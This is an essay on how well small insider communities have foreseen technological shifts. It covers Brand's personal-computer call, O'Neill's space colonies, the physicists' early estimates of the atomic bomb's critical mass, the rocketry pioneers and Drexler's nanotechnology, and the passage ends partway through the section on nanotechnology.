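# When small insider communities have foreseen technological shifts, and when they have been wrong

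## What counts as an early insider call and how to judge one

Small technical communities have sometimes foreseen a major technology years before markets and governments did. A few physicists took the atomic bomb seriously before the Second World War began, and some programmers expected ordinary people to have computers when almost nobody had one. Other communities, just as expert and confident, have predicted technologies that never arrived. Both kinds of cases can help outsiders judge how far to believe a small group close to a technology when it says that technology will soon change the world.

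Two predictions from the early 1970s sounded much alike. Stewart Brand (1972) wrote in *Spacewar*, a Rolling Stone article, that "computers are coming to the people", at a time when a large research computer cost $300,000. Less than two years later, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) wrote in *The Colonization of Space* that people could build self-sufficient settlements in space "within the next two decades", the first of them, with 10,000 inhabitants, perhaps as early as 1988. Both men thought the necessary knowledge already existed. They also shared a backer, a small Californian charity called Point. Brand had co-founded it in 1971, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Point foundation records*, and O'Neill thanked it for supporting the first public meeting on his colonies. Brand's prediction came true, but nobody has built a space colony.

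### Three claims in one call

An insider community is a small group whose members work on a technology or follow it closely, know one another's work, and share information or arguments that outsiders lack or ignore. The programmers Brand visited at Stanford and Xerox were one such community. Members need not hold a job in the field. Brand, for example, had a biology degree and wrote for magazines. A call is a claim, on record before anyone knew the outcome, that a technology will or will not bring about a large change. The definition includes negative claims because some of insiders' most famous calls ruled something out.

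Most calls combine three claims, and a call can be right about one and wrong about another. The feasibility claim is that someone can build the technology. The timing claim gives a date by which it will be built or widely used. The effects claim is about how it will affect the economy, war or daily life.

Brand did well at predicting what was feasible and what effects it would eventually have, but poorly on timing. He looked at a news-wire service running on the ARPA Net, the military-funded network that then linked about 20 computer centres, imagined it reaching household terminals, and wrote "so much for newspapers (in present form)". He wrote the same about record stores. Alan Kay at Xerox was designing the Dynabook, a hand-held computer meant to cost under $500, and Brand wrote that it could be available in two or three years if Xerox chose to make it. Xerox did not, and nobody sold anything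 like it in the 1970s.

O'Neill's claim about timing was clearly wrong. His claim about feasibility is harder to judge because nobody has tried, and so is his claim about effects, that nearly all industry could leave the Earth within a century. Like Brand, he hedged. His dates were the earliest possible, and everything depended on work beginning soon. A defender can fairly say that it never did. That defends his engineering but not his forecast, because a large part of what readers needed to know was whether anyone would pay for the work.

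### Famous hits and famous blunders

Brand's sentence is worth quoting today because it came true. Similar sentences in the same magazines, about technologies that never caught on, go unread. This is hindsight selection, the bias that arises because people remember correct early calls and forget mistaken ones. A list of famous hits is useless for estimating a base rate, which is how often calls of a given kind have come true, because the list leaves out the misses.

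Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, distinguish two errors that lists of success stories can lead to. The first is looking only at successes, so that a trait just as common among failures seems to explain success. The second is choosing a trait and then choosing successes that have it. In their illustration, four of five hand-picked successes share a feature, but only six of all 17 successes have it, and in the whole population the feature is associated more with failure than with success. In the history of technology, the same errors can make insiders' early conviction look like a sign that a technology will succeed, even if it was just as common among technologies that failed.

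Knowing that a set of examples is one-sided does little to stop it from swaying people. Lifchits and colleagues ran an experiment using five very successful companies, including Facebook and Spotify, that each had both a founder who finished college and one who dropped out. One group of participants saw only the graduates' names, another saw only the dropouts', and a third saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout would build a billion-dollar company, with a dollar at stake. The analysis included 1,317 people, and all those who saw examples had confirmed that they knew the selection was one-sided. Among those who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who saw no examples and 32% of those who saw dropouts. Someone who has just read a book about Xerox's research centre is in much the same position.

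A correct extreme prediction may even count against the person who made it. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derive this from a formal model and find results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. According to NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, so they are often among those who ever get one right. The result carries over from economic forecasts to inventions only by analogy, but it is still a reason to ask for a forecaster's whole record.

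A forecaster's full record is often hard to find, partly because forecasters choose which of their predictions to highlight. Luu reviewed futurists' predictions and found that the poor predictors rarely examined their errors and used a few hits to promote their next predictions. Critics can be selective too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on one insider's misses, acknowledges that its examples were the ones that came to mind first.

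### The dispute over Ord's and Yudkowsky's cases

Lists of expert blunders have the same defect as lists of correct predictions. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns against betting our lives on eminent scientists' assurances that a technology is impossible or far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) had already argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that key inventions very often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the people about to make them. Both writers cite the same three cases. Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, just before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and ran one three years later. Wilbur Wright supposedly said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also cites the general surprise at Hiroshima.

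Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, accepted most of Ord's conclusion but doubted his evidence. Rutherford's remark irritated Szilard into looking for a way to harness atomic energy, so the prediction helped to bring about its own failure, and Rutherford may have been hiding what he really thought. Fermi said that by "remote" he meant a ten percent chance, and only a fair sample of his other forecasts could show whether he judged badly or was unlucky. Hiroshima was a surprise because governments had worked hard to keep the bomb secret, so it is a poor guide to fields that publish their research. Ord's only source for Wright's prediction is a speech Wright gave in 1908. Wright might have embellished the story, or he might have made the prediction out of frustration with his glider tests.

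Aird's larger objection applies even if all four cases are sound, because they weren't chosen at random. Ord and Yudkowsky had a point to make, and they probably found the cases by looking for support or by borrowing from each other. In a footnote, Aird describes the evidence as roughly that people who went looking for expert blunders found four. They would almost certainly have found four whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so the list can't be used to tell which is the case.

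One commenter objected that technology looks less predictable when dismissing a discovery provokes someone to make it, and Aird largely conceded. Another thought Fermi's ten percent was a distraction, because an expert who privately means ten percent but publicly says "remote" misleads listeners as badly as one who is wrong, and because Fermi clearly lacked most of the information he needed. A third said people can learn a lot from a very small sample, and Aird agreed, provided the sample is representative.

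In what seems the best reply, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even hand-picked cases are some evidence if they come from a small enough pool. Suppose only a hundred inventions in history were really important, and the aeroplane and the atomic bomb are two of them. Then at least 2% of important inventions surprised nearly everyone. That minimum is enough for Ord, who only wants to stop people staking everything on an expert's "never". It doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim of "very often", and Aird is right that someone would have to count the cases to establish that.

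Yudkowsky's second argument relies less on counting anecdotes. He writes that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. If so, an expert's sense of difficulty is weak evidence about when a solution will arrive.

### How much a convinced group should move a forecast

Aird's footnote is an informal use of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To apply the ratio, one converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

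Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 80% of the technologies that brought a real shift had a group of convinced insiders beforehand, as did 20% of those that brought none. The ratio of these two rates is 4. Suppose also that 5% of candidate technologies bring a real shift, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. For a technology with convinced insiders, the odds are multiplied by 4 to become 4 to 19, which gives it a 4/23, or about 17%, probability of bringing a real shift.

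Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 are real shifts, and 40 of those have a convinced group. Of the 950 that come to nothing, 190 also have one. So only 40 of the 230 convinced groups are right, or about 17%, even though 80% of the real shifts had a convinced group. That 17% is also the base rate for insider calls in this imaginary world.

The result depends mostly on how many non-shifts attracted believers. If 60% of them had, the ratio would drop to 1.3 and the 5% would rise only to about 7%. If just 2% had, the ratio would be 40 and the answer about 68%. Histories of invention provide some evidence for the 80% but very little for this second figure, because few people write the history of a thing that did not happen. Yudkowsky suspects that excited futurists and sober scientists were saying much the same things decades before each breakthrough as they were just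 before it. If he is right, excitement alone has a ratio close to 1 as a sign that the breakthrough is near. The ratio might be much higher for a group that has checked a calculation or used a working machine.

Measuring how often early insider calls prove right would require better records than anyone has for technology as a whole. A researcher would start with a list of candidate technologies from some past year, drawn from sources that could not know the outcome, such as grant applications or the technical press of the time. The researcher would then use dated documents to identify which candidates had a convinced group behind them. Someone who had not seen those documents would judge the outcomes, using a rule and a deadline set in advance. Without a deadline, no call could be counted as wrong, because an unbuilt technology such as O'Neill's space colonies could always be described as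 late.

Most of the work would be collecting failures, since real shifts are rare. Lifchits and colleagues describe a shortcut, the case-control method: collect the rare successes, draw a random fraction of the failures, and correct for the uneven sampling. That would give the 80% and the 20%, but the 5% requires a separate count of the whole field. They also show that a sample of successes alone can be informative if it is representative and the trait's overall frequency is known. The usual stories meet neither condition. Kokotajlo suggested a list of trend-breaking inventions as a less biased sample, but everything on such a list worked, so it could supply only the 80%. Systematic counts of old forecasts are closer to what is needed, though they mostly score predictions rather than communities.

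### Four questions for every case

In the meantime, the argument has to rest on individual cases, and anyone can explain away those that don't fit. One of Aird's commenters complained that there are too many ways to decide that a failed prediction was never a serious one. Asking the same four questions about both hits and misses leaves less room for such excuses.

*Did anyone write the claim down beforehand?* Brand and O'Neill both published their claims, with dates. Wright did not. In a 1908 speech, he said he had predicted that men would not fly for fifty years, but Time reports that he said a thousand in 1901. A claim that changes this much in retelling is not much use as data.

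*Was it specific?* O'Neill gave a population, a date and a budget close to that of the Apollo programme. "Computers are coming to the people" has no date or number, and it is hard to say what would have refuted it. O'Neill's more specific forecast was the one that failed. Detail makes a forecast easier to check, but not more likely to be true.

*Who disagreed at the time, and why?* If everyone agreed, the insiders had no special insight to credit. O'Neill struggled for several years to get his studies published. According to Brand, computer makers like IBM had no interest in letting many users share one machine, because customers would get far more out of the hardware they already had. A scientific referee's objection should be weighed differently from the reluctance of a company with sales to protect. Rejection alone doesn't show whether a call was right, since it happened in both cases.

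*What did the insiders know that others did not?* Brand had spent evenings watching people use the machines to play games, write their theses and split a commune's grocery bills. Few readers of Rolling Stone had seen anything of the kind. O'Neill had calculations, which any physicist could check, and cost estimates for rockets that did not yet fly. A working machine is not necessarily better evidence than a calculation, since the physicists who took the atomic bomb seriously in 1939 had no working machine either.

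## Calculating that a device is possible: physicists and the atomic bomb

Those physicists had only calculations to rely on, and until 1940 the calculations were either incomplete or about the wrong device. A careful outsider who followed their work from 1933 would have had good reason to change their mind several times.

### A chain reaction without a fuel

In the early 1930s, physicists who wanted to break up atomic nuclei fired protons and alpha particles at them. Both carry a positive charge, as does the nucleus, so the nucleus repels them. Even fast protons hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of 1933 was based on this physics, and Albert Einstein and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr shared his doubts. Those doubts were sound for that method, but in 1932 James Chadwick, who worked in Rutherford's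 laboratory, had discovered the neutron, which has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at every step and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret.

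Szilard knew of no such element. His main example was a relay between carbon and beryllium, in which a carbon nucleus would absorb a double neutron and emit a single one, and a beryllium nucleus would then do the reverse. Nobody had ever observed a double neutron, and the reaction could not have grown because each step would trigger only one more. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction uses up energy. Nobody could have built a bomb or a working reactor from the patent.

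Szilard's defenders can answer some of these criticisms. Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, and according to the atomic masses that others had published, the beryllium reaction should have released energy. In an early version of the application, Szilard described chains of ordinary neutrons, named uranium as a candidate, and wrote that he could produce an explosion above a critical thickness. These are fair points, but he picked uranium because it emits alpha particles. He did not know that uranium atoms could split, and a chain reaction in uranium works only because they do.

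Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, to check whether he deserved his reputation for foresight. The summary of her report, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, credits him with predicting a chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and the part such bombs could play in a conflict with Germany. He deserves that credit much more for the general idea than for the mechanism. In 1934, an outsider should have understood him to be claiming that a chain reaction and a bomb would be possible if someone found an element that multiplied neutrons. Nobody had found one, so a low probability was reasonable, but it was already clear that finding one should raise it.

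### Fission and the neutron count

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split roughly in two, and they calculated that each split released an enormous amount of energy. The important question was now whether each split also released neutrons, and how many.

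When Fermi put the "remote possibility" of a chain reaction at ten percent, no one had yet measured how many neutrons a splitting nucleus gives off. He doubted there would be enough to keep a reaction going, and ten percent was a defensible estimate at the time. His quarrel with Szilard was largely about how to act on it. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) quotes Szilard's recollection that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought "the conservative thing was to play down the possibility", while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions.

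The estimate was out of date within weeks. By mid-March 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and the group around Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University had both detected neutrons from fission. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, and in April the Paris group estimated between three and four. The true value is about 2.5.

An outsider who read these papers should have concluded that a chain reaction was quite likely, but there were good reasons to doubt that a bomb was possible. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many of the neutrons without splitting, and Bohr had argued that the fission seen with slow neutrons came from the rare uranium-235, the other 0.7%. Physicists who imagined a bomb in 1939 therefore pictured tons of natural uranium, and Bohr, Fermi and Joliot all doubted that it would ever work. Weart considers them entirely correct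 about bombs of that kind. In the summer of 1939 the best-informed view was that uranium might yield power some day but probably not a weapon. But hardly anyone had asked what would happen if the two kinds of uranium were separated.

### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

By then Frisch was in Birmingham, where Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, held the chair of theoretical physics. Peierls had already derived a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (Shifman, 2020), Frisch first assured Peierls that Bohr had ruled out a bomb, but a few days later he asked Peierls about pure uranium-235. They had an answer within days and set it out for the British government in March 1940 in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940).

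A sphere of uranium is critical when fission produces neutrons exactly as fast as they escape through the surface. How big that sphere must be depends on how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, its mean free path. This in turn depends on the cross-section, the effective target area that each nucleus presents. Nobody had measured the cross-section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission and assumed 10⁻²³ cm². They took the density of the metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which means about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre. The rest is short:

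- Mean free path: 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm.
- Critical radius, for 2.3 neutrons per fission and no appreciable scattering: 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm.
- Critical mass: 4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams.

A bomb must also release its energy before it blows itself apart. Frisch and Peierls estimated that with slow neutrons, the neutron population would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of 2.7. In that time the hot uranium would expand and the neutrons would escape, so the bomb would be little better than an ordinary explosive. With fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, the same growth would take about four billionths of a second. By their estimates, a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

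The weak point was the assumed cross-section. The critical radius is proportional to the mean free path, which is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius. So if everything else stays the same, halving the cross-section multiplies the critical mass by eight.

Frisch and Peierls's fission cross-section was about eight times too high. They used 10⁻²³ cm², or 10 barns, whereas the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives 1.2 barns as the best modern figure. He thinks a Paris measurement misled them because it covered every kind of collision in natural uranium, not just fission. By the cube rule, correcting this error alone raises the critical mass from 600 grams to about 350 kilograms. The true figure is 46 kilograms because other errors worked the opposite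 way. Uranium metal is denser than they assumed, fast fission releases nearly 2.6 neutrons, and scattering slows the neutrons' escape.

Merle Tuve in Washington had already published a better measurement. James Chadwick, by now Britain's leading nuclear physicist, remembered Tuve's data, which implied a cross-section of only about 0.4 barns. With that value, the same arithmetic gives a critical mass of more than nine tonnes, back in the range that had made physicists dismiss the bomb. Neglecting scattering exaggerates the figure, but a careful outsider in March 1940 still couldn't have relied on the 600-gram estimate. The sensible next step was to measure the cross-section at once.

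James Chadwick suspected that Tuve's value was too low, since a uranium nucleus is physically larger than that, and he organised measurements at Liverpool. Frisch and a colleague got 2.3 barns at Birmingham in 1940, and the Liverpool group then found between 1.5 and 2.1, depending on the neutrons' energy. By the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee, the group of physicists that the British government had asked to study the bomb, could give a range. Mark Chadwick collects the successive estimates:

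| Date | Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Critical mass, bare uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 10 | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee, most likely | 2 | 9 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee, pessimistic | 1.5 | 43 kg |
| April 1943 | Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos | 1.5 | 60 kg |
| Today | Modern data and simulation | 1.24 | 46 kg |

The conclusion that a bomb was possible held even though the critical mass was 46 kilograms, 77 times the estimated 600 grams. The conclusion required a mass that an aircraft could carry and a fast reaction. An aircraft could still carry 46 kilograms. A smaller cross-section means that neutrons travel further between fissions, but the delay is still a matter of billionths of a second.

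The claims about production were less accurate. Frisch and Peierls proposed to separate the uranium by thermal diffusion, in which the lighter atoms in a gas drift towards a hot surface. They estimated that 100,000 tubes would yield 100 grams a day. At that rate, it would take six days to produce 600 grams and 460 days to produce 46 kilograms. If they had used the right cross-section, they might have written a much less urgent memorandum. Thermal diffusion also turned out to work poorly on uranium.

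### Why German physicists did not reach the same conclusion

Fission was discovered in Germany, which still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. The army drafted him and others in September 1939 to find out whether uranium had military uses. But they never produced a calculation comparable to the Birmingham one, and historians disagree about how much that mattered.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that Germany never started work on a bomb. They find that Heisenberg gave nuclear explosives about half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, that nobody in the German project worked on fast neutrons in uranium-235, and that nobody in authority asked for a bomb concept on which to base a decision. They reject the historian Mark Walker's conclusion that, although the state made no industrial effort, the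 scientists worked as hard as their resources allowed.

The other reading is that the Germans understood enough and judged the effort too great. Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war, writes in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016) that by 1941 Heisenberg considered a bomb possible in principle but too large an industrial undertaking for wartime. The government accepted this in 1942 and dropped the military project. In Gottstein's account, Heisenberg was relieved because the decision spared him a moral choice.

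Heisenberg's figures fit the first reading better. When a field marshal asked him in 1942 how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, he reportedly answered "about the size of a pineapple". An army report from the same year, perhaps based on his estimate, gives 10 to 100 kilograms. On 6 August 1945, as a prisoner at Farm Hall in England, he at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima because he could not see how the Americans had got two tons of uranium-235. Otto Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms. Eight days later, Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a correct theory of the bomb. Someone who had worked the number out carefully would hardly have been so inconsistent, and even Gottstein, who defends him, accepts that Heisenberg never calculated a precise value.

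Even a good calculation might not have changed the decision. Popp and colleagues agree with Heisenberg's practical conclusion about a uranium bomb. The US separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about three times as much as Germany's V-2 rocket programme, and by the end of the war the site was using almost 1% of American electricity. Popp and colleagues think Germany could at best have made a few bombs from plutonium, an element that forms in reactors, and only if it had begun by about mid-1940.

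The Germans were probably right that Germany could not build a uranium bomb during the war, but wrong to think that its enemies probably couldn't either. The case also shows how outsiders can read too much into the silence of able people. The absence of a German bomb proposal was weak evidence about whether a bomb was possible, because the people who could have written one had not worked through the problem.

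### Secrecy and the official response

After 1939, even a diligent outsider would have found the evidence harder to get, because the physicists began to hide it. Szilard had proposed this in 1935. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot in Paris, warning that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that publication might have to stop. Fermi's reply to the same idea was "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to hold back the Columbia results if the majority wished it. Szilard's friends won over several laboratories and expected the main British journals to cooperate.

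Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his group needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. According to Weart, they also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. A mistaken press report had convinced them that the secret was already out in America. On 22 April they published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and alarmed scientists in Britain and Germany soon contacted officials. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. The chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German War Ministry on 24 April (Schaaf 2025, *Heisenberg, Hitler and the "Uranium Club"*).

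The second attempt to withhold papers succeeded. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors in February 1940 and persuaded others to do the same, including Louis Turner of Princeton, whose paper suggested a route to plutonium. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress the finding, but agreed when a senior colleague asked. Then, in June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection with bombs. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to set up a committee, without government involvement, that screened American papers on fission before publication.

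Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though MIRI adds that this may have made little difference, since the project was far behind for other reasons. Secrecy denied outsiders the usual means of checking a claim, but the absence of papers was itself a clue. Gottstein reports that Soviet scientists, looking through American journals during the war, noticed that every physicist capable of working on a bomb had stopped publishing.

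The British government took up the proposal quickly but without much conviction. The committee that became MAUD first met on 10 April 1940, within weeks of the memorandum. Henry Tizard, the scientific adviser who had called for the committee, thought "the probability of anything of real military significance" was "very low". Fifteen months later the committee reported that a uranium bomb was practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It expected a bomb to be ready in about two years.

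In the United States, Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, and he set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, which did very little. When Szilard raised the question of secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. The American experts were also behind on the physics. In May 1941, a review led by the physicist Arthur Compton still discussed bombs that used slow neutrons, more than a year after Frisch and Peierls had explained why those would fail.

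The British sent Briggs their reports and heard almost nothing back. In late August 1941 Mark Oliphant, who had passed on the original memorandum, flew to the United States to find out why. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Britain's Early Input* (2014), he found that Briggs had locked the reports in a safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant told the members that they must work on nothing but the bomb, which would cost $25 million, and then lobbied scientists with more influence. Two senior Americans visited Britain in October, and James Chadwick told them that with pure uranium-235 the chance of an explosion was 99%. In November Compton's committee put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms and called the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

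The army's Manhattan Project began in August 1942, twenty-nine months after the memorandum, and the laboratory at Los Alamos opened the following March. The delay was due partly to the circumstances of the war and partly to problems common to most official responses to new technology. Grace found no sign that the Briggs committee caused the later acceleration, so Szilard's best-known intervention may have mattered less than Oliphant's flight.

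### What made the call checkable

"The only uncertainty concerns the critical size for the bomb," Frisch and Peierls wrote. They said that separating a small amount of uranium-235 and measuring it would settle the question, and that other experiments could provide strong support in the meantime. Within a year, physicists at two universities did such experiments using natural uranium, without building any part of a bomb.

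The formula also had few inputs, so James Chadwick could pick out the suspicious one, compare it with published data and work out how a correction would change the answer. He did not have to trust the authors' judgement or share their fear of Germany. Compton's committee later went over the same numbers, partly to verify the British result, and the wide range of its estimates reflected how much was still unknown.

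Frisch and Peierls also proposed a way of making the material for the bomb, which Eric Drexler could not do for the molecular machines he later calculated to be possible. Their method was poor, but it showed what a substitute had to do, and the MAUD Committee replaced it with gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through a fine membrane.

Their statement about "the only uncertainty" was nevertheless too confident. They admitted that they lacked the experience to estimate the cost of a separation plant, yet they called it "certainly not prohibitive", a claim that no laboratory measurement could have tested. Oak Ridge alone cost about 1.2 billion dollars, nearly fifty times what Oliphant had quoted for the whole bomb. The first uranium weapon was ready four years after the MAUD report instead of the expected two.

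## Sound physics without a route to production: spaceflight, space colonies and nanotechnology

The pioneers of spaceflight also began with a calculation, a simpler one than the bomb required. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the first mathematical argument that spaceflight was possible. The Romanian-German Hermann Oberth and the American physicist Robert Goddard came to the same conclusions, according to Siddiqi's *Making Spaceflight Modern* (2007). All three were right about the physics. As far as anyone has shown, O'Neill was also right about the physics of space colonies, and Drexler may have been right about that of nanotechnology, but only the rocket pioneers found someone to pay for each step.

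### The rocket equation and its critics

A rocket speeds up by throwing mass out behind it. The speed it gains is

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with its propellant (the fuel and the oxygen to burn it), and m₁ is its mass when the propellant has gone.

To reach low orbit, a rocket must be able to gain about 9.4 kilometres per second, including the speed it loses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, its mass at takeoff must be about 23 times its mass after burning its propellant, so only 4.4% of the takeoff mass can be anything other than propellant. If engines and tanks make up 10% of the takeoff mass, the rocket cannot reach orbit even without cargo.

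If two stages each supply half the speed, each burns 79% of the mass it starts with. Its own hardware takes up another 10%, which leaves 11% for whatever it carries. A 100-tonne rocket can therefore lift an 11-tonne second stage, which puts about 1.2 tonnes into orbit. The two-stage rocket does better because it drops the empty first stage instead of carrying it to orbit.

Oberth published his calculations in a 1923 book that inspired German enthusiasts to form the Society for Space Travel in 1927. *Verein für Raumschiffahrt*, a reference entry on the society, records around 500 members and a rocket fired to 2,000 feet in May 1931. Americans founded a similar society in 1930 and the British in 1933, and there were also groups in Moscow and Leningrad. Goddard had launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, but he "wanted nothing to do with the enthusiasts", according to Ingenium's *Zoom,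 zoom, zoom, fly me to the Moon*.

Some critics of early rocketry misunderstood the basic physics. A New York Times editorial in 1920 argued that a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against, and that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". The newspaper ran a correction on 17 July 1969, when Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA* (2009) reprints the correction.

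Better critics accepted the rocket equation but thought the flight would need too much fuel. In 1941 the Canadian professor J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at takeoff to carry one pound to the Moon and back. He had assumed a slow exhaust and a wasteful flight path. Both assumptions greatly increase the result, because the takeoff mass grows exponentially with the required change in speed divided by the exhaust speed. In the single-stage example above, cutting the exhaust speed from 3 to 2 kilometres per second raises the mass ratio from 23 to 110. An outsider deciding whom to believe needed to check the inputs to the calculations, as James Chadwick did with the critical mass.

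The enthusiasts worked from sound physics. Smithsonian Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* describes members of the British Interplanetary Society working on a Moon rocket by the summer of 1939. One member, the writer Arthur C. Clarke, told fellow airmen during the war that the rocket would be as tall as St Paul's Cathedral. Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013) notes that this is within a few feet of the height of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

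None of the societies could have paid for such a machine. The German one collapsed in 1933, partly for lack of funds and partly because the Nazi government opposed private experiments, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. But several of its members, including Wernher von Braun, went on to build rockets for that government, and Sergei Korolev of the Moscow group became the chief designer of the Soviet space programme. Armies wanted rockets that could reach the next country, even though these were no use for exploring space. Governments paid for bigger and bigger missiles, and in 1957 one of Korolev's put the first satellite into orbit.

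### What O'Neill's colonies needed

O'Neill's followers founded the L5 Society in 1975. They named it after a point on the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay in place, and they promised to disband the society at a mass meeting there. It merged with another space group in 1987, before any colony had been built.

O'Neill had calculated that his first colony would weigh about 500,000 tonnes. He proposed to get about 98% of this from the Moon, where escaping gravity takes roughly a twentieth as much energy per kilogram as on Earth. That left about 10,000 tonnes to launch from Earth. His budget was around $30 billion in 1972 dollars, so even if he had spent all of it on launches, he could have paid at most $3,000 a kilogram.

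O'Neill was counting on the space shuttle and vehicles derived from it. NASA had planned for dozens of shuttle flights a year, but the fleet managed nine in its busiest year. The cost of the whole programme, spread over its 135 flights, came to more than $50,000 per kilogram launched, or over $8,000 in 1972 dollars. This was nearly three times his absolute ceiling, and it covered only the trip to low orbit.

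The price of launching freight to low orbit has since fallen enough to fit O'Neill's budget, but several decades later than he needed. In the early 2020s SpaceX was selling flights on its partly reusable Falcon 9 for between $3,000 and $4,000 a kilogram, or around $500 in 1972 dollars. Nobody has built the lunar mine, the electromagnetic launcher or the orbiting smelter that would supply the other 98%. O'Neill hoped the colonists would pay their way by building solar power stations in orbit and selling the electricity to Earth, but investors would have had to fund most of the system before it sold anything.

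### Drexler's argument from molecular machinery

Eric Drexler joined the space-colony movement as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He later applied the movement's method to very small machines, using known physics to design what nobody could yet make.

Drexler began with living cells. A ribosome is a molecular machine that builds proteins by joining smaller molecules in a specified order, and some of those proteins work as motors, pumps, cables or driveshafts. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) calls biology "an irrefutable proof of concept" for building complex things from individually placed molecules. In a 1981 paper, he argued that engineers could learn to design new proteins that would assemble themselves into simple machines. Those machines would build better ones from tougher materials, which would no longer need the watery interior of a cell.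 Eventually, this process would lead to an assembler, a device able to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern".

Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and co-founded the Foresight Institute, which became the centre of a small community. His technical book *Nanosystems* followed in 1992. By then he was proposing a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven instead of swarms of microscopic assemblers, according to Foresight Institute's *Part I*. The expected effects came from the rule that a moving part a million times smaller can run a million times faster, so a factory made of such parts would make a million times more product for its weight. Two members of the community, J. Storrs Hall and Robert Freitas, separately estimated that the mature technology could replace every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week.

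### The missing first tool

Many chemists thought Drexler had not explained the hardest part, which was how to build his devices. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, said that relying on an assembler "simply gives a name to something you don't know how to do". He compared it to discussing how to make cars in a world without lathes or drill presses. He said "Maybe" when asked whether Drexler's devices would work if someone could build them.

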